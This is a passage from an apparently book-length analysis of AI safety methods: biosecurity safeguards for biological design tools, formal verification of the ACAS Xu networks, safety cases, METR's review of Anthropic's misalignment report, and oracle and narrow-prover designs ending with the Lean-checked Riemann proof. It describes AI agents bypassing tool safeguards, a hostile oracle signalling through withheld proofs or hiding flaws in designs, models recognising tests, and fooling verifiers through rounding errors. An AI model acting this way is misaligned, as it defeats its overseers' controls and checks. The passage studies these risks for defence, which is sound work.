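That difficulty affects the whole subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, explains that treaties, national security laws and the danger of publishing harmful information restrict what researchers can test. Researchers often study harmless tasks that resemble the dangerous ones, so the lack of direct demonstrations is only weak evidence that the risk is small.

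I think the critics are largely right about the 2022 list, but their argument is weaker for biology. Someone who wants a lethal chemical doesn't need a new one, whereas a new pathogen might do something that no natural one does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some models can generate designs for pathogens more harmful than their natural equivalents. Researchers have used a biological model to generate a significantly modified virus, though it infects bacteria, not people. The report also notes that AI-generated designs often fail, so people have to test them to find the ones that work.

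### How many tools cause concern

RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, published the first Global Risk Index for AI-enabled biological tools in 2025. According to RAND, the team looked at more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries, then assessed 57 of the most capable in detail. It rated 13 of them red, meaning a high priority for risk mitigation, and 15 amber, meaning they need case-by-case review. The remaining 51% needed no immediate action, according to a presentation of the results (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index*).

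The 23% applies only to the most capable tools. The 13 red tools are about 1% of all the tools the team found, but the team did not assess the others in the same detail, so the overall share could be higher.

Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) are fully open source, so anyone can download and modify them. But the index counts accessibility as part of the risk, which makes an open tool more likely to get a red rating than an equally capable closed one. Some of the link between openness and concern therefore comes from the scoring method.

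The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a separate survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools, or about 11, had any safeguards. Many of the rest may not need them. A program that classifies images of healthy cells, for example, is of little use to an attacker. The number of high-risk tools with working safeguards would be a more useful figure.

These counts also go out of date quickly. According to Zakaria, most of the 57 frontier tools had appeared within 18 months of the research, and Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a newer database with 1,196 models. RAND is developing a continuously updated successor to the index. *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a public website with summaries, more detailed assessments for trusted governments, and a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tools.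 RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

### Withholding data, limiting access and screening orders

Developers and governments can make misuse harder in three main ways, each acting on a different part of the combined system of tool and user.

**Withholding training data** limits what the tool can find. For example, a developer can leave out data on dangerous pathogens so that the model makes poor predictions about them. This does little harm when the intended users don't need the data, but vaccine researchers may need it. The protection is also hard to preserve once a model is public, because other people can train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers have not thoroughly tested many of these safeguards and that users can remove them from models whose weights (the numbers set during training) can be downloaded.

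**Managed access** limits who can use a tool. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, distinguishes it from guardrails built into the software. NTI proposes a framework for rating each tool's risk, giving different groups of users different levels of access, and checking that applicants are legitimate. Google DeepMind already restricts its protein designer AlphaProteo to selected researchers. Urbina and his colleagues suggested similar limits for drug-discovery software, with credential checks and a cap on the number of molecules each user could generate.

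Managed access keeps the tool fully capable for approved users, which data exclusion can't do. But it has to begin before release, since nobody can recall a program that thousands of people have copied. Zakaria points out that many biological tools need only modest computing power and open data, so somebody refused access to one tool may be able to find or build another. Von Csefalvay argues that such controls would slow down honest scientists without stopping a determined state or a well-funded group. That may well be true of states, which have their own chemists, but it is less convincing for a lone attacker with little money or training. I found no study that measures how many such attackers managed access would stop.

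**Screening DNA orders** happens later, when someone tries to turn a design into physical material. DNA manufacturers compare each order with sequences of concern and can refuse to fill it. They don't need to know whether a program produced the design, or which one.

AI protein-design tools created a problem for this method because they can produce sequences that are unlike those the screening software was built to detect but may keep a harmful function. Developers updated the software after researchers at Microsoft exposed the weakness. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested four updated programs on AI-redesigned proteins of concern whose sequences had been split into short pieces. Two reliably detected even short pieces, which exceeds the standard in the American screening framework, and upgrades improved the other two. This is the best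 evidence for any of the three protections, but it covers only known kinds of dangerous protein, and Horvitz stresses that new approaches are needed as design tools improve.

Screening also works only where suppliers use it, and an open letter in June 2026 called for making it mandatory. Screening does not cover small molecules like those in the 2022 experiment, for which governments rely on chemical controls.

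### When a language model operates the tool

Until recently, design tools were also hard to use, which helped protect against misuse. Users had to pick the right program, prepare its input and interpret technical output. Language-model agents can now do some of this work.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models at RAND. Many scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but they did worse when given a realistic biological task and left to work out which function it required. In two case studies, the agents could operate specialized tools, but most could not do so consistently, often because they mishandled data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. Models available only through their developers' services often refused risky tasks, especially those involving viral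 proteins.

These results cover only the first steps of using a tool, and hands-on laboratory work is harder to automate. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that agents are increasingly good at planning and coordinating software or robots, but still struggle with delicate manual work, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. Agents therefore help some people much more than others. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) similarly argues that what matters is what a person can do at the bench, where many small decisions never appear in a written protocol.

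The evidence on how much language models help with that work is mixed. OpenAI's 2025 model o3 outperformed 94% of experts in a written test of troubleshooting virology procedures. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, early studies that gave people access to AI found little or no benefit over the internet alone, while a more recent study found that it helped substantially with harmless tasks that stand in for weapons work. The early studies were small, and models have improved greatly since then. Skill, materials and laboratory work probably remain larger barriers than design, but the skill barrier is getting lower.

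Agents may also weaken several protections at once. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that agents could help users restore abilities that a developer had filtered out, approximate a restricted tool from public research, or bypass safeguards inside a tool. If agents did all three, data exclusion, managed access and built-in guardrails would fail together, the kind of shared failure Drexler asked about in 2015. DNA screening is less exposed to this risk because the supplier runs the check and can refuse the order, whatever software the customer used.

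A language model can also make misuse easier to detect. Nobody sees what a person does with a downloaded design tool, but a company that hosts a language model can refuse requests, record which tools the model operates, and investigate suspicious users. The Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring whole sequences of actions, since each step may look innocent alone. Companies can't do this when an open-weight model runs on a user's own computer, so the remaining checks are mostly physical, such as suppliers that screen orders and laboratories that check who their customers are.

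## An aircraft collision-avoidance network and what proof can establish

The main worry with a collision-avoidance system is error. Misuse is a minor worry because everyone involved wants the aircraft to miss each other. A prototype called ACAS Xu is the best-studied case of using formal verification to rule out such errors in a neural network. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, or a model of it, satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated range. Researchers proved several useful properties of ACAS Xu's networks, but others later found encounters in which the same networks failed to keep two aircraft safely apart.

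### From a lookup table to 45 small networks

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft when to turn. It uses seven facts about an encounter: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It chooses one of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (keep going), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3 degrees a second.

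The developers worked out the best advisories in advance, balancing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored them in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a replacement made of 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network takes the other five facts as numbers and scores every advisory, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

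In flight, the networks do a fixed amount of arithmetic with about 13,000 stored numbers and don't search for anything, so the answers to Armstrong's four questions are much the same as for a calculator. The risk is that a network only approximates the table and may give a bad advisory in some situation.

Engineers can check a table entry by entry, but a network also produces outputs for all the values between the entries. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even ten billion tests would cover only 100 values of each of the five inputs, and the network could still be wrong between those values.

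Proof is feasible here partly because the network has only five inputs. A verifier can divide the range of each input in half and check the resulting 32 boxes separately, then divide any difficult box again. A small color photograph supplies 3,072 inputs, so halving every range once would produce $2^{3072}$ boxes.

The networks' structure also helps. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive (the neuron is "on") and 0 otherwise (it is "off"). For any given pattern of on and off neurons, the network is a linear formula. The infinitely many possible encounters therefore fall into a finite number of linear cases, although the upper limit is $2^{300}$, or about $2\times10^{90}$.

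### How the proof works

For example, suppose a network has two neurons and an input $x$ between −1 and 3. The first neuron outputs $\max(0,x)$, the second outputs $\max(0,x-1)$, and the network's output $y$ is the first minus twice the second. Treating each neuron's output as either zero or positive gives four combinations.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Inputs | Formula for $y$ | Range of $y$ |
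|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On | Off | 0 to 1 | $x$ | 0 to 1 |
| On | On | 1 to 3 | $2-x$ | −1 to 1 |
| Off | On | None | None | None |

The last combination is impossible, since $x$ can't be below 0 and above 1 at once. In all the others the output is at most 1, which proves that it never exceeds 1 for any input in the range. The claim that the output never falls below 0 is false, because $x=3$ gives −1. Testing only −1, 0, 1 and 2 would have missed this, since the outputs there are 0, 0, 1 and 0.

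Checking every combination is infeasible with 300 neurons. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, avoids checking most of them by extending the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. To search for a violation of the property, it gives every quantity in the network a provisional value, temporarily lets some of these values break the ReLU rule, and repairs them one at a time.

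In the paper's example, the two neurons output $\max(0,x)$ and $\max(0,-x)$, and the network adds them. Reluplex checks whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0, so the output is too low. Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and the first neuron must then output 0.5 as well. But that neuron's input is still 0, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which means $x$ must be 0.5. The second neuron now receives −0.5 and correctly outputs 0. All the constraints are now satisfied, so Reluplex has found an answer without splitting the problem into cases.

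Reluplex splits on a neuron only after it has had to repair that neuron five times. It also uses the limits on each quantity to work out early whether neurons must be on or off. In the first example, if $x$ lay between 1.5 and 3, both neurons would have to be on and only one case would remain. In the aircraft networks, splitting on about a tenth of the neurons was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no violation exists, so the property holds.

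The general problem is NP-complete, so some networks of modest size may take impossibly long. On these networks, though, Reluplex answered all eight simple test questions, each within 93 seconds. The best of five general-purpose solvers answered three, each within four hours, and two of the others answered none.

### What Katz and colleagues proved

The researchers then tested ten properties that matter for flying. Two of them require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. Both held for all 42 networks they checked.

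Another property is that when an intruder is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" should stay below a fixed threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on the other four. Engineers know that those four are unsettled, whereas an ordinary test that misses an error gives the same result as a test of a network with no errors.

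One property did not hold. When the aircraft are well separated vertically and the last advisory was "weak left", the network should either repeat it or advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an encounter in which the network it checked did neither, contradicting the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the team planned to remove it by retraining. Retraining changes the network's numbers, so the old proofs no longer apply and new ones are needed.

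### The wrong property

A proof covers only the property someone wrote down, which may differ from what they care about. One of the ten properties required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring option when the intruder is distant and slow. It failed for 35 networks because they strongly favor repeating the previous advisory, so a network that has just advised a turn may continue to advise it. The researchers later judged this behavior acceptable, which means the property was too strict.

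The more serious mismatch is that each of the ten properties concerns a single advisory, and none requires that the aircraft avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories, each of which changes the positions that the networks receive a second later. Katz and colleagues recognized this and proposed further work to verify that following the advisories prevents collisions.

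In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) studied the system in a closed loop, in which each advisory turns the aircraft and the new positions go back into the networks. They found unsafe encounters by grouping similar situations together and working backwards from collisions to see which earlier situations could lead to them.

In one encounter that the paper lists second by second, the intruder approaches from almost directly behind. The networks keep advising a weak right turn while the distance shrinks from about 4,200 feet to 2,500. They switch to a strong right turn only seven seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation, and two seconds later the distance is below 1,800 feet. None of the properties described above covers this encounter, so the networks could satisfy all of them and still give this advice.

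### The wrong model of the surroundings

A second difficulty is that a proof about collisions needs a mathematical model of how aircraft move. Bak and Tran assumed conditions that favored the system, including perfect sensors, immediate obedience to each advisory, and an intruder that flies straight. Failure under such easy conditions is strong evidence of a real problem. A proof of safety under the same conditions would have been much less convincing, because real intruders turn and real aircraft respond late. If two aircraft fly toward each other at 300 feet a second each, they get 3,000 feet closer during a five-second delay.

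Simplifying a problem to make a proof possible can widen this gap. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between verification programs. One task is to prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable. The programs analyze a small neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion, because the network is easier to analyze than the equations themselves. A successful proof shows that the controller can stabilize the imitation, but only experiments can show how closely the imitation matches a real drone in a gust of wind.

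Pernicious policies in evolutionary search exploited the same kind of gap, scoring well because the simulator left something out. Verification at least doesn't reward a network for finding such an omission, but the proof won't cover a danger that the verifier's model leaves out.

### The wrong model of the machine

Even if the property is correct and the model of flight is realistic, a proof may not hold for the computer that runs the network. Most proofs treat the network's numbers as exact, but real hardware rounds them. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, so adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0 instead of 1.

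Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that people can exploit such errors systematically. They efficiently found inputs that proved a verifier wrong about an existing network it had declared robust. They also designed networks that make another type of verifier give the wrong answer. A dishonest supplier could in principle use this method to sell a network that passes verification and then misbehaves. Jia and Rinard recommend that verifiers model every rounding step accurately, or at least allow for the largest error it could introduce.

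Reluplex is also prone to rounding errors, because exact arithmetic would have made it at least ten times slower. It measures its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. Katz and colleagues say that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee that they're correct.

Rounding was still a problem in 2026. In earlier competitions, the organizers accepted counterexamples that broke the rules by a tiny margin, so one program could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers would count as correct. The new rules require the input to satisfy its limits exactly, and an output that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 can't be used to mark another program's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that results in the closest cases still depend on which software runs the network.

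Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. The winning program gave one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, and the fourth-place program gave 94. The organizers hope to eventually require each program to output a proof that other software can check. People would then need to trust only the checker, as they already do with some theorem provers.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

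The 2026 competition included networks far larger than those in ACAS Xu.

| Network | Stored numbers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of picture | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 |

The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Progress since 2017 has been rapid. Reluplex took more than two and a half hours on average for each of those 41 proofs, while the contest allows only 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu question.

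A network's size is a poor guide to how much anyone has proved about it. Most of the image questions are about whether a slight change to the pixels of one photograph could alter its label. For the vision transformers, the change is at most one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Only 18 of the questions are about VGG-16, so we can learn almost nothing about it from the 94% figure, and in some of those 18 only a single pixel can change. None of these proofs shows that a network recognizes pedestrians reliably.

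Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network in the competition labels 83.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, and a verifier can prove that small changes won't affect the answer for 66.0%. When the allowed change is four times as large, the figures for a network of the same design are 57.2% and 35.5%. The leading verifier left 5% of 60,000 questions about networks of this kind undecided, even with 1,000 seconds per question.

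The sentence classifier shows how far verification is from covering a chatbot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the classifier then decides, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Verifiers prove facts only about the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Including the language model would require verifying a vastly larger network, and nobody knows how to write "never helps plan an attack" as a set of inequalities.

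### Arguing from what a model cannot do

For systems this large, developers rely on tests and put the results into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides such a case into claims, arguments and evidence. In an inability argument, for example, the claim might be that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack. The argument might be that any model capable of the attack could also do certain easier tasks, and the evidence would be that this model fails those tasks in tests.

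The logic is sound if the easier tasks are necessary and the model can't do them, but a test shows only that the model didn't do them when tested. If a model fails 300 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level, which is enough for an attacker who can keep trying. This estimate also assumes that attackers word their requests as the testers did, and a model's behavior can change greatly with the wording. Some abilities may not show up in any ordinary test. For example, Leela's network found correct chess moves in its middle layers and then didn't play them.

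The argument can also stop holding when the model changes. Lee and colleagues note that developers discover what a large model can do only after training it, and that further training can change its abilities. A business that builds a product on another company's model may not control when that model is updated. With ACAS Xu, by contrast, engineers know when they have retrained a network and can run the proofs again.

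Adding tools can also undermine the evidence without changing the model. A model that fails at long multiplication will pass once it has a calculator. The same applies to software that lets a model search the web, keep notes or retry failed steps, so a test of the model alone may be a poor guide to the product that people use.

Lee and colleagues propose that developers update safety cases continuously, using results from testing and monitoring. This should catch many changes that a developer makes or can observe. It offers much less protection when other people download a model and modify it on their own computers.

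### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a prominent example. In the section on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developers didn't intend, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also makes claims about how well it has aligned its models and how likely its safeguards are to prevent harm. Anthropic lists several ways the case could fail. The models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes or increase suddenly with scale, and models might recognize tests more often than it thinks.

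In October, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

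The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it is an informed outside opinion, not a fresh test of the models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR kept all its conclusions. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capability, each more capable model gives less reassurance, and better safeguards or alignment would have to make up the difference.

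Signs of this appeared within weeks. In early November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private information. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Developers who rely on an inability argument therefore have to repeat their tests for each new model, while the tests become less informative.

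## Theorem provers whose answers are checked by a small program

In some kinds of work, such as theorem proving, people can rely on a system's answers without first showing what the system can't do. The program that looks for a proof can be very powerful and poorly understood, because a much simpler program checks the result, and people need to trust only the checker. In November 2026, this arrangement passed its hardest test so far when the checker verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis far too long for anyone to read. The guarantee covers only the answer, not the system that found it.

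### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which people write mathematical statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can cite, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

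A person, a search program or a language model writes the proof, usually with tactics, which are short commands such as "use induction" that generate the detailed steps. A small program called the kernel then checks those steps against the rules of logic. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains that acceptance depends only on the kernel's check of the finished proof. Tactics can therefore contain mistakes without doing harm.

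Take the statement that $0+n=n$ for every whole number $n$. Lean defines addition by two rules, in which $S(b)$ means the number after $b$:

$$a+0=a,\qquad a+S(b)=S(a+b).$$

Neither rule covers a zero on the left, so the statement needs a proof.

| Line | Claim | Reason that the kernel checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0+0=0$ | First rule, with $a=0$ |
| 2 | $0+k=k$ | Assumption about some number $k$ |
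| 3 | $0+S(k)=S(0+k)$ | Second rule, with $a=0$ and $b=k$ |
| 4 | $0+S(k)=S(k)$ | Line 3, with $k$ in place of $0+k$ (line 2) |
| 5 | $0+n=n$ for every $n$ | Induction, from line 1 and the step from line 2 to line 4 |

For line 3, the kernel puts 0 and $k$ into the second rule and compares the result with the claim. If a searcher tried to prove the whole theorem in one line by citing the first rule, the kernel would reject the proof, even though the theorem is true, because that rule has its zero on the right. The kernel checks a proof the same way whether the searcher thought of induction by luck or by insight.

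Producing a convincing but false proof would be a pernicious policy, in Armstrong's sense, for a system rewarded for impressing mathematicians. A system rewarded only when the proof-checking kernel accepts its proof would get no reward for a false one, provided the kernel works.

### An oracle that reports one bit

Yudkowsky took this idea to its extreme by imagining an argument between a sceptic and someone who thinks question-answering AI is safe. If people seal the AI in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link, it can still manipulate whoever reads its answers. Suppose they also cut each answer to a few bits and ask which of two policies would be better for humanity. Nobody can check the answer, so a hostile AI could pick the policy that helps another hostile AI later.

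The final design removes nearly all of this freedom. People choose a statement in advance, and the AI tries to prove it in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), a standard set of axioms for mathematics. The proof goes straight into a verifier, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier, so nobody reads the proof. The sceptic agrees that this might work.

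Checking the AI's proofs with a small program might work because a correct verifier outputs 1 only if the statement has a proof, whatever the AI's goals are. The AI can still withhold a proof, so a 0 is little evidence that none exists. Over many questions, it could also send messages by choosing which proofs to withhold. If people ask about 20 statements that the AI can prove, it can choose among $2^{20}$ patterns of answers, or about a million.

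The sceptic still objects that the oracle is now useless, and asks how knowing that the Riemann hypothesis (the argument's example) is provable would save the world. Yudkowsky wanted AI that could help protect people from other, more dangerous AI. Researchers at MIRI, where he worked, rarely knew exactly which theorem they needed, because most of their work was thinking of theorems. If such an oracle had existed from the start, some fields of mathematics might be decades ahead, but MIRI's would be ahead by perhaps a month.

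An AI that suggested theorems would help more, but its suggestions would again give it a wide channel to people. It could propose a design for a future AI that contains a hidden flaw, along with a valid proof of some less important property. Yudkowsky's doubt depends on a demanding standard of usefulness, since even the single bit could be very useful to a mathematician.

### Limiting what the solver knows

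In 2015 Drexler proposed a less drastic approach that lets the solver give richer output but restricts what it knows. He assumed that developers already have AI that can improve other AI, that they can't see how it works inside, and that commercial pressure will lead people to use it anyway.

His first step is distillation. Developers would have the AI rewrite itself as the smallest program that can still learn a wide range of subjects when taught, rather than as the most capable program. A vocabulary takes up a lot of space and is easy to teach later, so the smallest program would leave it out. The program couldn't guess the missing words, because logic doesn't determine whether a dictionary should be in Chinese, English or Klingon. Specific plans for acting in the world also depend on facts about it, so distillation should tend to remove them too.

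One objection is that a hostile system could hide a plan inside parts that the learner needs. Drexler answers that distillation could build new, compact parts that do the same job, and that people can discard a needlessly complicated part without understanding it. This answer is weaker if the hostile system itself builds the replacements. To avoid this, he proposes returning to a version saved before any such problem arose.

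Developers would then teach copies of the learner separate subjects and record everything each copy receives. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. His examples of these specialists include superintelligent theorem provers, computer designers and engineers of hypersonic aircraft. The theorem prover is probably the easiest case, because mathematics requires no facts about people, politics or any human language.

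The specialist can also start each task from the same saved state, so it can't accumulate hints about the outside world over thousands of tasks. It receives tasks and returns results in a fixed technical format, such as mathematical expressions, so it has little opportunity to persuade anyone.

These limits mainly affect Armstrong's questions about finding and testing. A prover with no information about people can't work out which message would manipulate them. But Drexler admits that what a system could infer from informal knowledge of the world may be "extraordinarily hard to judge". A list of axioms is easy to audit for such inferences, but a library of textbooks is much harder.

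### Building a risky system from safe parts

A specialist tool usually solves only part of a problem, so people will want to combine several. Drexler sketches an engineering system in which one component talks with the user, another turns the conversation into a specification, and others propose designs, simulate them and score them. A catalogue stores good designs. He thinks people could build and use such a system safely, but warns that they could also combine safe components into a system with no effective limits on its abilities.

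Suppose one program drafts emails, another predicts how a given person will reply, and a third sends whatever message it receives. None of them can find, test and carry out a manipulative plan alone. But a short script could have the first program draft a thousand emails, use the second to pick the one with the most favorable predicted reply, and have the third send it. The combined system does everything on Armstrong's list, even though an inability argument might have been correct for each program.

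In his later report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler focuses on combining AI services. He describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, including some that develop new services. In this view, general intelligence is a property of the whole collection, and agents are one kind of product it can supply.

In the 2019 report, Drexler also relaxes the limits on knowledge, arguing that developers can restrict a system's task without restricting what it knows. A translation program, for example, may translate better with broad knowledge of the world, even though its task is still only to translate.

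Drexler applies similar reasoning to advice. Training an advisor to bring about good results favors advice that manipulates the client, but training it to predict the results of each option, assuming the client takes that option, doesn't encourage manipulation. This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection to general advisors, but Drexler expects that competition may still favor systems whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons. He also lists risks from malicious users, addictive services and people who use the services to build dangerous agents. He leaves open what conditions would prevent a collection of services from behaving like an agent.

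### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that Yudkowsky had used as his example. Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It has about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, which would take a person more than six months to read at one line per second without breaks.

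The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, and their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), describes four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was in Mathlib before the proof existed, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) records. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement. Several kernels, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The kernels read an exported list of proof steps that can't run as a program, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered.

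Individual mathematicians ran further checks. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one, so the proof cannot depend on altered definitions. One independent kernel, nanoda, checked the full proof in less than 28 minutes. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

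People knew from the checks that the hypothesis is true before they understood why. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by November 22 and still relied on 13 intermediate claims that it did not prove outright. Yudkowsky's oracle would have given mathematicians the same "yes" and then destroyed the proof. Mathematicians kept the proof because they also want its ideas, and so they accepted the larger flow of information from the AI that the oracle was meant to prevent.

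### General models and narrow provers

The checkers worked without any information about what had produced the proof, as the theory predicts. But the searcher, Claude, was very different from Drexler's ignorant specialist. It is a general model that can discuss politics, write software and imitate a human correspondent.

AlphaProof (Google DeepMind, 2024) is closer to the ideal of a narrow tool. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes its design. A version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems, from school exercises to competition questions, into Lean statements. AlphaProof then learned by reinforcement learning, trying to prove statements and getting feedback from Lean. For a hard problem, it could generate many variants and train on them before trying again.

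AlphaProof and a separate geometry program solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 28 of 42 points, the level of a silver medal. Experts had first translated the problems by hand. AlphaProof depended on a general language model for its training problems, so its developers had already combined a narrow system with a broader one.

Later specialised systems improved quickly. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists their results on the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition for university students. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11, and AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent each solved all 12. Aristotle, which combines a model trained for proof search with a stage of informal reasoning, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad.

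General models have since taken on much larger projects. In September 2026 an internal Anthropic model translated a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a task the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had been working on himself, as he recounts in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Hales reports that the model wrote 13 million lines in 11 days. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, had taken people about 20 work-years and was about 500,000 lines long. Ordinary mathematicians now use general models too. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how anyone who subscribes to a leading model can verify their own papers.

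This evidence does not rule out that a narrow prover could have found the Riemann proof. Jiang and colleagues warn that results from different systems are not directly comparable, because the systems differ in computing budget, available libraries and who translates the problems. Nobody has given a general model and a specialised one the same open problem and the same resources. Specialised systems are still producing major results, including a verified classification of the finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics.

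The shift still weakens the hope that narrow tools will be powerful enough. Mathematics should suit them better than almost any other subject because it requires few facts about the world, yet the most famous result came from a general model. One likely reason is that mathematicians don't only prove given statements. They also choose definitions, search the literature and decide which intermediate results to aim for, and broad knowledge helps with all of these. A general model can also explain its proof, which gives people another reason to prefer it, much as Gwern argued that people would prefer agents to tools.

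Drexler's 2019 account, in which a system knows a lot but has a limited task, fits the Riemann proof better than his 2015 account. Developers can put a general model behind an interface that passes on only proofs that the kernel accepts. The model behind this narrow interface is still general, and it stays safe only as long as nobody gives it another way to act.

### When the formal statement is wrong

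As with the aircraft networks, a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), another post on Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that $a^n+b^n\neq c^n$ for all natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ whenever $n$ is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false.

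Anyone who tried to prove the theorem would soon notice that mistake. A mistake that makes the statement cover too few cases is more dangerous. If the statement covered only numbers that are both zero and positive, it would be trivial to prove because no such numbers exist, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

Experts can easily check two lines, but some statements depend on many definitions. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that a proof exists, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

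Readers can also wrongly assume that Lean code released with a paper covers the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 mathematical results in October 2026. According to Xena, about 38 of these files, or 13%, do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany, though OpenAI had never said that they did.

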